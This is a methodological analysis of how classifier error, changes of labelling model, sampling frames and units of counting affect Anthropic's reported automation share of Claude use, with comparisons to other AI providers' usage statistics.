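Part of the gap could also come from conversations that received no label. Sonnet 4 labelled 49% of conversations as automation and 47% as augmentation, so automation made up 51% of the labelled ones. For Sonnet 3.7, Appel and colleagues report only the automation share, 45%. If Sonnet 3.7 left 10% of conversations unlabelled, automation would make up 50% of its labelled conversations, close to Sonnet 4's 51%.

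Anthropic changed the classifier again, to Sonnet 4.5, for the November 2025 sample. It noted the switch and said the effects of changing models are usually "modest", but published no re-run of either sample. The only published measurement of such an effect is the 4-point gap in August, and the November fall was also 4 points. If the new switch could move the share by up to 4 points in either direction, changes in behaviour could account for a fall of anywhere from 0 to 8 points.

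The November shift appeared across many kinds of work, which is good evidence against a change in the mix of tasks as the explanation. It is not evidence against a classifier effect, because the same model labels every kind of work. If Sonnet 4.5 is slightly more likely than Sonnet 4 to label a conversation as task iteration, the measured share of task iteration will rise across occupations. The same applies to Appel and colleagues' finding that directive use had risen in a wide range of occupations by August.

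Increasing the sample from one million records to ten million would reduce the sampling margin from about 0.1 points to about 0.03, but it would not change the gap between the classifiers.

### How labelling errors change a share

Suppose that every conversation really is either automation or augmentation, and that careful human readers could tell which. A classifier can then make two kinds of mistake, and two numbers describe how often it avoids them:

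- Sensitivity (Se) is the fraction of true automation conversations that the classifier labels as automation.
- Specificity (Sp) is the fraction of true augmentation conversations that it labels as augmentation.

Let p be the true automation share and q the share the classifier reports. Correctly labelled automation contributes p × Se to q. Augmentation that the classifier mistakes for automation contributes (1 − p) × (1 − Sp). Therefore

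q = p·Se + (1 − p)(1 − Sp)

and, solving for p,

p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

The second formula works only if Se + Sp is greater than 1. If the sum is exactly 1, the classifier does no better than a biased coin, so q is the same whatever people do.

The accuracy figures in these examples are invented:

| True share (p) | Se | Sp | Reported share (q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.85 | 0.85 | 43% |
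| 50% | 0.85 | 0.85 | 50% |
| 40% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 48% |
| 35% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 44.5% |

In the first row, 40 of 100 conversations are automation, and the classifier correctly labels 34 of them. It also mislabels 9 of the 60 augmentation conversations as automation, so it reports 43 automation conversations instead of 40.

As long as Se and Sp stay the same, errors make real changes look smaller. Subtracting one period's formula from another's gives

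change in q = (Se + Sp − 1) × change in p

If the classifier's sensitivity and specificity are both 0.85, changes in the true share are multiplied by 0.7, so a rise from 40% to 50% appears as a rise of 7 points instead of 10. When the two error rates are equal, they also pull the reported share towards 50%. The Claude.ai figures have all been fairly close to an even split, but this is therefore weak evidence that the true shares are.

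If Se and Sp change, the errors can create a trend. Suppose the true share stays at 40% while the company replaces a classifier whose Se and Sp are both 0.85 with one whose Se is 0.90 and Sp is 0.80. The reported share rises from 43% to 48%. If the true share falls to 35% at the same time, the reported share still rises, from 43% to 44.5%. Neither classifier is clearly worse, since both have the same multiplier of 0.7, but the second labels conversations as automation more often.

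The August re-run cannot show which model was closer to the truth. If the true share was 45%, for example, Sonnet 4 could have produced the 4-point gap by correctly labelling 9 percentage points more of the delegated conversations than Sonnet 3.7 did, which would be an improvement. It could also have produced the gap by mislabelling 7 points more of the collaborative ones, which would make it less accurate.

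A net gap of 4 points also gives only a minimum for how often the two models disagreed. They might have differed on 4% of the conversations, all in the same direction, or on 30%, with 17% moving one way and 13% the other. To find out, one would need a table showing, for each Sonnet 3.7 label, how Sonnet 4 labelled the same conversations.

Using the same classifier for every sample would help, but it would not guarantee stable error rates, because a model may classify some kinds of conversation less accurately than others and the mix can change. Suppose it recognises 95% of short automation conversations but only 75% of long ones. If the two kinds are equally common, Se is 0.85. If long ones grow to three quarters of the total, Se drops to 0.80. With Sp still at 0.85, a true share of 40% is then measured as 41% instead of 43%. This matters for Claude.ai because features such as file creation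 and memory changed what a conversation looks like during the period the series covers.

The two-way formula simplifies a choice among five modes, which can be confused with one another in 20 ways. Of these, 12 move a conversation between automation and augmentation. Mistaking a directive request for a feedback loop changes the directive share but not the automation share, since both modes count as automation, while mistaking task iteration for a feedback loop raises the automation share. A classifier's overall accuracy therefore does not determine how far off the automation share will be.

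### What Anthropic has checked

Handa and colleagues had human raters judge whether the collaboration label on each of 150 conversations was the best of the five. The raters agreed with 136 of the labels (90.7%). This is the main published evidence that the labels are accurate, and it is encouraging because chance alone would produce far less agreement among five options.

If 9.3% of labels are wrong, the automation share can be off by at most 9.3 points, which happens when every mistake crosses the boundary between automation and augmentation in the same direction. The original 43% could then correspond to a true share anywhere between about 34% and 52%. The mistakes probably largely cancel out, so the true share is likely much closer to 43%. For instance, the second formula gives 41% when Se and Sp are both 0.907. But Handa and colleagues do not break down the 14 disagreements by mode,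 so readers cannot check how many crossed the boundary or in which direction.

The agreement rate is also uncertain because it is based on only 150 conversations. With 136 agreements, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 85% to 94%.

The labels may also look more accurate than they are because the raters assessed labels the model had already chosen. Someone who sees "task iteration" next to a borderline conversation may well accept it, even though they might have picked "feedback loop" on their own. A stricter test would have two people label each conversation independently, without seeing the model's answer. Their agreement with each other would also show how much accuracy to expect. If two careful readers agree only 85% of the time, a model that matches one of them 95% of the time has probably learned that reader's habits. Handa and colleagues do not report how often their raters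 agreed with each other.

Anthropic's privacy rules allow its researchers to read conversations on which users have submitted feedback, so all 150 conversations the raters read came from that group. Handa and colleagues acknowledge that these probably differ from ordinary use. They could be easier to classify if people who give feedback also tend to state clearly what they want, or harder if people mostly give feedback when a conversation has gone wrong and passed through several stages.

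The check applies to the model that labelled the first sample. Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 might each be more or less accurate. A more capable model will presumably make fewer mistakes, but those mistakes could still be more skewed toward automation or augmentation, and that skew matters more for a trend than the number of mistakes.

*Economic primitives* describes a second round of testing, for nine new classifiers that estimate things such as task length, AI autonomy and whether Claude succeeded. For Claude.ai, Anthropic compared the model's ratings with a human researcher's on a small set of conversations with user feedback. For the API, it used a mix of internal and synthetic data. Anthropic revised or dropped the classifiers that did badly. It called the remaining nine "directionally accurate" but warned that none was exact.

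These tests show how much prompt design can matter, although they did not cover the five collaboration labels, which already existed. Asking the model to reason before answering substantially improved its estimates of autonomy and task length, and Anthropic left that step out for the other measures. For task success, a simple question matched human ratings better than a detailed one. The wording of the collaboration prompt could therefore also change the automation share, even with the same model.

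"Directional accuracy" requires little more than that Se + Sp be greater than 1, so that a higher true share gives a higher reported one. That is enough to support the finding that API traffic is more automated than chat, where the gap in August was 28 points, but not to measure a 4-point change between two samples with different classifiers. A classifier with Se and Sp of only 0.55 would be directionally accurate but would report a 10-point rise as 1 point.

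### Conversations that are hard to label

The formula assumes that each conversation has one correct label, but many do not. Someone might ask Claude to draft a complete grant application and then ask six short questions about the funder's terminology. The classifier labels a conversation by the pattern that appears in the most exchanges, regardless of how much work each one involves. It would therefore count this conversation as learning, which is a form of augmentation, even though most of the work was delegated.

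Two reasonable classifiers are most likely to disagree on conversations with several stages. If one counts messages and the other goes by the user's main goal, they will label the grant application differently, and both labels would be defensible. Longer conversations have more room for multiple stages.

A learning experiment gives some idea of how common mixed use can be. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) asked 211 undergraduates to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay about it in up to 35 minutes. About 70% of the students allowed to use AI did so. From these students' ChatGPT logs, Contractor and Reyes classed 61% of the AI users as augmentation users, who worked with the AI, 9% as automation users, who had it do the work, and 27% as mixed users, who did both.

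With only two categories, the automation share would depend almost entirely on how the mixed group was classified. It would be 9% if they all counted as augmentation users and 36% if they all counted as automation users. These are shares of students in one task, not of conversations, so they can't be used to estimate the level on Claude.ai. But a 27-point range is large enough that a rule for mixed cases matters as much as the accuracy of the labels.

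In the experiment, Contractor and Reyes could also compare the labels with what the students produced, a check that the index lacks. An AI-text detector flagged more of the essays as users moved from augmentation to mixed to automation, as one would expect if the labels describe real differences. Automation users also submitted better-rated essays than students without AI, but this advantage was gone a week later, when everyone had to write unaided. The groups were small, with probably fewer than ten automation users, and the students chose how to use the AI. Their usage was also easier to classify because the researchers had set the task and knew what each student was trying to do.

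The classifier's error rates may also vary by language. Handa and colleagues give one overall accuracy figure, with no separate results by language. If a classifier misses polite or indirect requests for refinement in some languages, it will label more conversations in those languages as automation. Suppose the true automation share is 45% in each of two languages and Se is 0.90 for both, but Sp is 0.90 for one and 0.80 for the other. The reported shares would be 46% and 51.5%.

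Classifier errors that vary with language could distort comparisons between countries. Appel and colleagues found more delegation in countries where fewer people use Claude, even after adjusting for the mix of tasks. The difference may well be real, but adjusting for tasks would not remove these errors. They could also shift the overall trend if Claude gains users faster in some languages than in others.

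Another concern is that Claude models label conversations in which Claude models took part, since language models that grade answers may favour their own. To avoid this, Jadhav and Danve (2026), in *The AI Skills Shift*, used fixed scoring rules instead of a model when they tested four language models on workplace skills. However, fixed rules don't guarantee better measurements. The models averaged 61.0 on hard tasks and 53.2 on easy ones, which Jadhav and Danve attribute to the longer answers that hard tasks produced.

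Favouritism is less of a problem for collaboration labels than for grades, because the label mainly describes what the user did. It is a more serious problem for Anthropic's measure of task success, where Claude judges whether Claude succeeded. Claude's replies can still affect the collaboration label indirectly. If a new Claude model adds explanations to the code it writes, a classifier may more often classify the user as wanting to learn. Labelling the same conversations with another company's model would test for this, if users had agreed to it.

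Anthropic has also changed the labelling model as the models in its products have changed. When the automation share rises, it is therefore hard to tell whether people are delegating more because the product models are better or the newer labelling model is recognising delegation more often.

### Changing what counts as automation

Even if every label were correct, the share would depend on how the labels are grouped. Jadhav and Danve took the five modes from Anthropic's data on 3,364 tasks and reported that 78.7% of interactions were augmentation and the other 21.3% were directive requests. Their augmentation total includes feedback loops (32.5%), which the index counts as automation. With the index's grouping, the same data would give 53.8% automation and 46.2% augmentation.

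Jadhav and Danve describe feedback loops as people repeatedly refining the AI's output, which is close to the index's definition of task iteration. The regrouping therefore seems to rest partly on a different understanding of the label, although one could defend it by pointing out that the user is still involved. Jadhav and Danve also cite the index as finding roughly four times as much augmentation as automation, but Handa and colleagues' figures, 57% augmentation and 43% automation, give a ratio of about 1.3.

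The 32.5% share for feedback loops calls for caution because the category made up only 10 to 14% of conversations in the Claude.ai samples. The higher figure may come from averaging over tasks, which counts rare tasks as much as common ones. Either way, the choice of grouping changes the result by 32.5 points, about eight times the gap between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4.

The same regrouping would remove automation's narrow lead in August 2025, the best-known turning point in the Claude.ai series. If feedback loops were counted as augmentation, augmentation would have led that month by about 57% to 39%, and automation would not have led at any point in the series.

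*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) defines automation and augmentation differently. It calls a step augmented if an AI carries it out and a person verifies the output, and automated only if the output goes on to the next step unchecked. In the paper's example, a data scientist defines a question, finds data, builds an analysis, drafts a report and presents the findings. If the AI does the middle three steps and the data scientist checks only the finished report, then finding the data and building the analysis are automated, and drafting the report is augmented.

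The index would probably treat that request as a single directive conversation and count it as automation. Under Demirer and colleagues' definition, it contains two automated steps and one augmented step. A directive request for a short translation, which the user then reads and corrects, would contain no automation under their definition. Their definition is more relevant to unattended actions because it depends on whether someone verifies the result. But chat transcripts often don't show this, so no classifier could apply the definition reliably to the existing records.

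Anthropic has published the five labels separately for many of its samples, which lets readers regroup them. Readers still cannot use the labels to apply definitions like Demirer and colleagues', which require information that none of the labels contain.

### How to measure and correct the errors

The simplest remedy is to label an overlapping sample with both the old and the new classifier at each change. Statistical agencies do something similar when they revise the basket of goods in a price index, so that the revision does not look like inflation. Suppose Anthropic had labelled the November 2025 conversations with Sonnet 4 as well as Sonnet 4.5, and Sonnet 4 had given an automation share of 47%. Then the switch would account for 2 points of the 4-point fall, from 47% to 45%, and the other 2 points, from 49% to 47%, would have appeared even without it.

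The two classifiers could be compared on a random sample rather than a million conversations. If they disagreed about 16% of conversations, with 10% moving one way and 6% the other, a sample of 10,000 would measure the 4-point difference to within about 0.8 points, because both would label the same conversations. It would be sensible to run both classifiers on samples from both periods because, as the formula shows, the difference between them depends on the true share as well as on their error rates. The 4-point gap from August therefore cannot simply be subtracted from another month's figures.

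Overlaps make successive figures comparable, but they don't remove errors that the classifiers share. If both models misclassify the same half of learning conversations as directive requests, they will agree on those conversations and both be wrong. Correcting the level of the share requires human labels.

One option is to estimate Se and Sp from hand-labelled conversations and put them into the second formula. Epidemiologists use this method to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. The result can be sensitive to small errors in Se and Sp. For example, a reported share of 45% implies a true share of 43% if Se and Sp are both 0.85, but 36% if they are 0.90 and 0.80.

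If the hand-labelled conversations are a random sample of the same traffic, there is an easier way:

corrected share = classifier's share in the full sample + (human share − classifier's share in the hand-labelled sample)

Suppose the classifier labels 45.2% of a million conversations as automation. In a random sample of 1,000 of these, it labels 45% as automation, while human readers label 41%. The classifier is 4 points too high in the sample, so the corrected share is 41.2%. This correction doesn't require separate estimates of Se and Sp. It also uses all million machine labels, because the sample is needed only to estimate the difference between the human and machine shares.

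The precision of this correction depends on how many conversations people read. The margins below assume that the classifier puts 10% of conversations on the wrong side of the boundary and errs about equally often in each direction.

| Conversations labelled by hand in each period | 95% margin for one period's share | 95% margin for the change between two periods |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 5.1 points | 7.2 points |
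| 1,000 | 2.0 points | 2.8 points |
| 5,000 | 0.9 points | 1.2 points |

A check of 150 conversations, like the one Handa and colleagues ran, is therefore too small to show whether a 4-point change is real. Checking a thousand conversations from each period would be enough. If a reader needs three minutes per conversation, each sample would take 50 hours, or 100 with two independent readers. That is a modest amount of work for a series that people quote in arguments about the future of work.

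Privacy is a bigger obstacle than cost. The correction works only if the hand-labelled conversations resemble the rest, and Anthropic's researchers can read only those on which users have given feedback. The company could ask a random selection of users for permission to read one conversation each. Those who agree would still differ from those who refuse, but Anthropic could compare the two groups without reading the text, using measures such as length, language and the classifier's label. It could then give more weight to the kinds of conversation that are underrepresented. Synthetic conversations avoid the problem of consent, and their author can specify the right label in advance. But they are likely to be more clear-cut than real ones, and the doubtful cases matter most here.

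The labelling will need repeated checks. In its June 2026 report, Anthropic called classifying Claude's work "a moving target" and expected AI systems to exchange more messages with one another, possibly in ways that simple classifiers cannot interpret. The five modes all describe how a human takes part in a conversation. When one agent instructs another, a classifier could label the first agent's messages as if a person had written them, and this error would grow as agents are used more.

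## How does the share depend on which traffic is sampled?

In August 2025, the automation share was 49% on Claude.ai and 77% on the first-party API. Anthropic used the same five labels for both, so the gap comes from which traffic it sampled and what it counted as one record. This 28-point gap is seven times as large as the gap between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4.

The sampling frame is the set of traffic the records come from. It matters especially for agents, because work that moves from a chat app to an agent moves into a different frame or out of the index.

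### What each frame contains and omits

Consumer chat is the only traffic that appears in every release. In November 2025, 46% of Claude.ai conversations were for work. But consumer chat leaves out companies that buy Claude for their staff. The research site Empirical Economics of AI lists Team, Enterprise and API customers as excluded from the first release, and Anthropic names only individual plans when describing the August and November samples. An employee who switches from a personal account to a company one therefore drops out of the chat sample, even if their work stays the same.

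The first-party API carries requests from other software, such as a support chatbot or a script that sorts invoices. Anthropic's definition of this traffic excludes requests sent to Claude through cloud resellers such as Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud Vertex. Companies that already keep their data with Amazon or Google have an obvious reason to buy there, so the missing traffic probably includes requests from many large firms.

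Coding agents that people run interactively appear in more than one dataset. The February 2026 API sample includes data from Claude Code, and Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) separately analyses about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. The same bug fix can therefore be one session in that study and dozens of records in the index.

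No release reports separately on agents that run with no person in the session. Suppose a company has an agent enter invoices into its accounts overnight. If the agent uses the first-party API, its calls may end up in the API sample, but nothing distinguishes them from other calls. If it uses Bedrock, its calls can't appear in the data. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* also points out that agents would lean towards automation, but that Anthropic did not track them separately in the November data.

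| Release | Chat frame | API frame | Known exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Free and Pro | None | Business plans, all API traffic |
| March 2025 | Claude.ai | None | All API traffic |
| September 2025 | Free and Pro, without flagged conversations | Customers with about half of first-party use | Business plans, other API customers, resellers |
| January 2026 | Free, Pro and Max | First-party traffic | Business plans, resellers |
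| March 2026 | Free, Pro and Max | First-party traffic, including Claude Code | Business plans, resellers |
| June 2026 | Chat and Cowork combined | First-party traffic | Resellers |

The June report also compares Claude Code with chat and Cowork, but its main text does not specify which plans the chat and Cowork figures cover.

Anthropic may have added Max, its most expensive individual plan, to the chat sample between August and November 2025, when the automation share fell from 49% to 45%. However, Anthropic's *Data Documentation* (2026) still labels the November sample "Free and Pro". Any effect was probably small. If Max supplied 5% of conversations and 30% of those were automation, adding them would have lowered the share by about 1 point. Even if none were automation, the share would have fallen by only 2.5 points.

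Appel and colleagues also excluded from their August sample any chats that Anthropic had flagged as potential trust and safety violations. This makes sense in a study of work, but it removes some of the misuse that an indicator of agentic risk should reflect. For their geographic analysis, they also dropped conversations that came through VPNs or hosting services. People often run scripts on rented servers, so this step may have removed some automated use of the chat app.

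The filters did not catch everything. Appel and colleagues found that a notable fraction of Utah's usage might come from coordinated abuse, and that the state's directive score was much higher than average. They concluded from robustness checks that this activity did not drive their results. But the pattern in Utah suggests that some abuse looks like heavy delegation, in which case removing flagged conversations would tend to lower the measured share.

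### What counts as one record

While a Claude.ai record is a whole conversation, Anthropic can analyse API traffic only as isolated pairs of one prompt and one response.

A lawyer might use a contract-drafting app built on Claude to write a termination clause, rejecting three versions and accepting the fourth. On Claude.ai this would be one conversation, which the classifier would probably label task iteration, but on the API it is four records. One of them might contain the instruction "make the notice period 60 days" and a revised clause. On its own, that looks like a task Claude completed in one go, so the classifier could reasonably call it directive. Even if the app resends the earlier messages with each request, the record ends with Claude's reply and doesn't show whether the lawyer accepted it.

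Splitting sessions into separate records affects the automation share in two ways: long sessions count more than once, and each piece is harder to label. Suppose an app has 50 delegated tasks with one exchange each and 50 collaborations with five exchanges each. If each session is one record, the automation share is 50%. If each exchange is one record, there are 300 records, and 250 of them come from the collaborations. If the classifier labelled all of these correctly, the share would be 50 out of 300, or 17%. If it mistook four fifths of the collaborative records for directive requests, the share would be 250 out of 300, or 83%.

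The API's unit of analysis could raise or lower the share. Anthropic could measure the effect by splitting its Claude.ai conversations into single exchanges, labelling a random sample of them without the surrounding conversation, and comparing the resulting share with the usual one. The users and tasks would be the same, so the difference would be due to the change of unit.

### What the 77% figure measures

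Appel and colleagues summarise their API result as "77% of business uses". This is a share of records, not of businesses or their projects. Suppose one company sends 910 automated requests and nine others send 10 collaborative requests each. Automation would account for 91% of the 1,000 records, although nine of the ten companies use Claude collaboratively. On the API, a single customer's software can send far more requests than any person could type. A chat user can also count more than once, but Appel and colleagues cite earlier work in which sampling evenly across users gave similar results to sampling conversations at random.

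The figure also describes only part of the API. Appel and colleagues sampled their million records at random from a pool of customers who accounted for roughly half of first-party use. They do not explain how Anthropic chose the pool, but they say the analysis respects Anthropic's contracts with customers, which may have excluded some customers. If automation made up 60% of the other half, the share for the whole first-party API would be 68.5%. In principle, it could be anywhere from 38.5% to 88.5%.

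Leaving out unlabelled records widens the gap between the API and chat automation shares from 28 percentage points to about 35. Automation made up 77 of every 89 labelled API records, or about 87%, compared with 51% of labelled chats.

The finding that automation outweighed augmentation in 97% of API tasks warrants more caution. To protect privacy, Anthropic hides small groups of records, and Appel and colleagues counted any hidden collaboration mode as 0%. For example, if a task had 16 directive records and 24 augmentation records (12 of task iteration and 12 of learning), and the cut-off were 15, only the directive records would be visible. The task would count as dominated by automation even though most of its records were augmentation. The same rule applies to chat, but augmentation is rarer on the API, so it is more likely to fall below the cut-off there.

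Even so, the gap between the API and chat is real. A developer whose software sends Claude 10,000 product reviews to sort has no reason to discuss each one. Other measures also support this. In November 2025, 74% of API records were for work, compared with 46% of chats. Anthropic estimated that the average API task took about 5 minutes with Claude, compared with 15 minutes in chat.

However, two other findings from November show why the 77% is a poor guide to how much freedom an AI has. Claude.ai users gave Claude more autonomy on average than API users did, even though the directive share was twice as high on the API. A task such as sorting a review may involve no human, but it leaves the AI little to decide. Scoring single steps could also lower the API's autonomy score, since one step from a long agent session may look trivial even when the agent planned the whole session.

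The success rate, as judged by Claude, was also lower on the API (49%) than in chat (67%). Anthropic suggests that chat users benefit from being able to clarify and correct. That is plausible, but some of the apparent failures may also be unfinished work, because a record from the middle of a session can show a step that hasn't succeeded yet.

### The API's fall in February 2026

The main text of Anthropic's *Learning curves* gives neither the size nor the cause of the sharp fall in API automation, and refers readers to a chart in the appendix. Business Data Solutions' summary of the PDF also omits both.

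PPC Land writes that the fall "reflects a shift in how workflows are classified", but Anthropic's main text does not support this. According to Business Data Solutions, the classification system was the same as in November, which counts against the simplest reading, that the system changed. The claim could still hold in another sense if the records themselves had become harder to classify.

That is possible because Claude Code, which splits coding work into small calls, had grown into a large part of the API sample. Anthropic uses this to explain why coding spread across more task categories, but not to explain the fall in automation. It also describes coding as moving from augmentative use in chat to "more automated workflows" on the API, so a sharp fall in API automation looks odd.

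The claim that more agent use lowered the measured share is therefore an inference; Anthropic has not reported it. This could happen when a programmer types "fix the failing login test" and leaves. Claude Code searches for the relevant file, reads it, edits it, runs the test, reads an error, edits the file again and reruns the test. The programmer delegated the whole job, but only the first call contains a request from a person. The later calls mostly pass the output of one tool back to the model. A classifier deciding how a user is collaborating with Claude may find no user in those calls and answer "None".

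Suppose that 50% of Claude Code calls and 80% of other API calls are labeled as automation. If Claude Code supplies 20% of the sample, the overall automation share is 74%. If Claude Code grows to 60% of the sample, the share falls to 62%, even though nobody delegates less than before.

The best evidence for this inference is that the unlabelled share must have grown, since augmentation rose only slightly. A good argument against it is that when a tool returns an error message and Claude tries again, the exchange looks a lot like a feedback loop, which counts as automation. Split-up calls could therefore raise or lower the share, depending on how the classifier labels tool output. A change in which customers Anthropic sampled could also have contributed.

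A breakdown by task would help settle this. For its January release, Anthropic documented a file that gives the collaboration labels for each API task and lists records with no collaboration pattern separately from filtered or unclassifiable ones. If an equivalent file for February showed a rise in "none" labels concentrated in coding, that would support the inference. If automation fell just as much in translation and customer service, Claude Code would be an unlikely cause. Publishing the API share with and without Claude Code would be a more direct test.

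### When work moves from chat to an agent

A shift to agents can lower the automation share in chat while delegation increases overall. In an invented example, people have 100 chats with an AI. Thirty are about coding, and 21 of those are automated. Of the other 70, 24 are automated, so the automation share is 45%.

All the coding then moves to an agent, where 27 of the 30 jobs are automated.

| | Before | After |
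|---|---|---|
| Automated chats | 45 of 100 (45%) | 24 of 70 (34%) |
| Automated agent jobs | – | 27 of 30 (90%) |
| All automated use | 45 of 100 (45%) | 51 of 100 (51%) |

Delegation rose by 6 points, although the chat figures alone show an 11-point fall. The additional delegated work went to an AI with tools.

In general, let m be the fraction of chats that move, a their automation share before the move, a′ their automation share afterwards, and b the automation share of the chats that stay. If b doesn't change, then

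change in the chat share = m(b − a)

change in the overall share = m(a′ − a)

In the example, m is 0.3, a is 70%, a′ is 90% and b is about 34%. The chat share falls because coding chats were more automated than the other chats. If 9 of the 30 coding chats had been automated, the chat share would have risen from 33% to 34% when coding moved to the agent. The overall share rises because people delegate more of their coding to the agent than they did in chat. If 18 of the 30 agent jobs were automated instead of 27, the overall share would fall from 45% to 42%, and if 21 were automated, it would not change.

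The chat share would fall even further if the 21 automated coding chats moved to the agent and the 9 collaborative ones stayed. Chat would then have 24 automated conversations out of 79, or 30%. This is plausible because people who already hand over whole coding tasks have the most to gain from an agent that can carry them out.

Anthropic's data suggest that such a move is under way. Between August 2025 and February 2026, the share of computer and mathematical tasks rose by 14% on the API and fell by 18% on Claude.ai. These figures don't follow individual users, so the fall on Claude.ai could also reflect an influx of people who ask about sport or recipes. Some evidence also suggests that a′ is higher than a. MediaPost's *Anthropic* reports that an early Anthropic study of 500,000 coding interactions found more automation in Claude Code than in Claude.ai.

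The change in the share can also reverse sign if the agent's work is counted by call. Suppose each of the 30 agent jobs takes 40 calls, which makes 1,200 records alongside the 70 remaining chats. If the classifier labels 30% of the calls as automation, the combined share is 384 out of 1,270, or 30%, a fall of 15 points even though people delegated more. In this example, the combined share rises only if the classifier labels more than about 46% of calls as automation.

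### Counting by conversation, tool call, token or hour

The share can depend as much on the unit counted as on which traffic is sampled. The following example is an invented day of AI use at a small company. Tokens are the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

| Type of use | Number | Tool calls each | Tokens each | Length each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collaborative chat | 80 | 1 | 3,000 | 15 minutes |
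| Delegated chat | 19 | 1 | 2,000 | 3 minutes |
| Delegated agent run | 1 | 400 | 2,000,000 | 5 hours |

The delegation share for the same day could be 20% or almost 90%:

| Unit | Delegated share | Part due to the agent run |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation or session | 20% | 1% |
| Hour of session time | 23% | 19% |
| Tool call | 84% | 80% |
| Token | 89% | 88% |

Counting conversations suits a study of people's habits, because it gives each decision to use the AI the same weight, but it works badly for agents. The agent run made 400 of the day's 499 tool calls but adds only one percentage point to the share, and it would add the same if it had made 4,000.

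Token counts are a good measure of computing use, and weighting by them gives more weight to work in which the AI has more autonomy. In its June 2026 report, Anthropic found that the kinds of output with higher autonomy scores in chat and Cowork also tended to use more tokens, with a correlation of 0.68. Work conversations that built apps used more than three times as many tokens as the median, while those that produced explanations used about a fifth, so an app counts for at least 15 explanations. But token counts are a poor measure of consequences, because an agent can use a million tokens reading old reports without changing anything, or a few dozen on a command that deletes a customer database.

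Hours could mean the time a task would take a person without AI or the time it takes with AI. Anthropic estimates that the task in the average Claude.ai conversation in November 2025 would have taken 3.1 hours without AI and took about 15 minutes with Claude. The time without AI is useful for questions about jobs, because it approximates the labour that AI might replace. For questions about supervision, the time an agent spends working without human input would be more relevant, though it can also mislead, because a fast agent can do a lot of damage in two minutes.

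Tool calls are the best unit to count when studying agents, because an AI agent affects the world through its tools. A plain count would still give too much weight to harmless steps, such as opening a file, and would treat a command that deletes one file the same as one that deletes 10,000. The most useful count would include only calls that change something, with each change rated by severity.

Each call would also need a link to its session. Without one, an analyst cannot tell whether 400 calls came from one unattended run or from 400 separate requests, or whether a person approved the plan beforehand. Anthropic's study of interactive Claude Code sessions found that people typically made most decisions about what to do and Claude made most decisions about how to do it. An analyst can see that division across a session but not in a single call. The study also found that Claude did more work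 per instruction when users had more expertise in the subject. If more work means more calls, an unlinked sample gives experts extra weight and does not show which instructions started the work.

Anthropic's published data allow rough versions of some of these alternatives. The January release gives the number of API records for each task and an index of their average cost. Multiplying the two gives customers' relative spending on each task, which an analyst could use to weight the tasks' automation shares. Because the release doesn't break down cost by collaboration mode, this would assume that automated and collaborative records cost the same within a task, which is doubtful. The documentation lists no measure of tool calls, so a count of actions would require new data from Anthropic.

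## Do other AI providers' data show more delegation?

No other provider publishes a figure equivalent to Anthropic's automation share, which has ranged from 41% to 49% on Claude.ai, and the closest figures are lower. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, which summarises a 2025 study by Aaron Chatterji and colleagues, reports that about 40% of ChatGPT messages asked for a task to be done. *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0* (Iscenko, Strand and colleagues, 2026) reports how often people asked Google's Gemini models to complete a task from start to finish. They did so in fewer than 10% of conversations about non-routine mental work, which takes judgement or creativity, and in more than a quarter of those about routine mental work. But each company counts something different, so these percentages don't show whose users delegate more.

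### One complaint, five labelling schemes

If a passenger asks an AI to write a complaint about a cancelled flight and email it to the airline, Anthropic's classifier would probably call this a directive request, which counts as automation. If the passenger instead reads a draft, asks for a firmer tone and sends the email personally, the conversation becomes task iteration, which counts as augmentation.

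OpenAI labels single messages, using earlier ones only as context. "Asking" messages seek information or advice, "doing" messages request a task or an output, and "expressing" messages do neither. OpenAI's published prompt includes "Rewrite this email to make it more formal" as an example of doing. A follow-up request for a firmer tone would therefore count as doing, even though it takes the conversation out of Anthropic's automation share. OpenAI samples personal accounts. The current version of the series, *Signals individual data* (2026), excludes business accounts and Codex, the company's agent for coding and other work.

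*Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study unrelated to Anthropic's interview study of the same name, analysed about 200,000 US conversations with the free chatbot Bing Copilot from January to September 2024. It used OpenAI's GPT-4o to match each conversation to O*NET work activities twice, once for the user's goal and once for the AI's action. For example, a user's goal might be to resolve a dispute, while the AI's action is to write a letter.

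In 40% of conversations, the user's goals and the AI's actions had no activity in common. That figure doesn't measure delegation, because it includes conversations in which the user still has to do the task. When someone asks how to fix a printer, for example, the goal is a repair and the AI's action is an explanation.

Perplexity, an AI search company, studied the agent built into its Comet browser in *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, 2025). The study counts a query as agentic only if the agent takes control of the browser or acts in another application, such as an email account, so sending the complaint would count but drafting it in a chat window would not. The data run from 9 July to 22 October 2025 and exclude business customers. They also exclude the rare queries that triggered more than one call to the browser or an application, which may include some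 of the most complex delegated work.

Google assigns intent labels only to work conversations, so the passenger's personal complaint would get none. If a company's travel manager made the same request, it could count as "Task Automation", or as "Partial Drafting and Generation" if the draft still needed substantial editing. But Google groups similar conversations into clusters, and a Gemini model chooses one label for each cluster based on its summary. If 40% of the conversations in every cluster were automation and 60% were drafting, every cluster could be labeled as drafting, making the reported automation share zero.

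| Scheme | The AI writes and emails the complaint | The AI drafts it, the passenger asks for a firmer tone and then sends it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Directive (automation) | Task iteration (augmentation) |
| OpenAI | One doing message | Two doing messages |
| Microsoft | Goal: resolve a dispute. AI action: write and send a letter | Same goal. AI action: write a letter |
| Perplexity | One agentic query | No agentic query |
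| Google | No intent label | No intent label |

If every passenger did what the last column describes, Anthropic would report 0% automation and OpenAI would report 100% doing. No conversion factor can make the two shares comparable, because the relationship between them depends on how often people revise what they get.

### How accurate are the labels?

Tomlinson and colleagues compared their model's labels with human ones on 195 conversations. Kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance and 1 for a perfect match, was about 0.51 between two people and 0.40 between people and the model. Raw agreement was well over 90%, but a rater who rejected every activity would be right about 99% of the time, because on average only about three of the 332 possible activities matched a user's goal.

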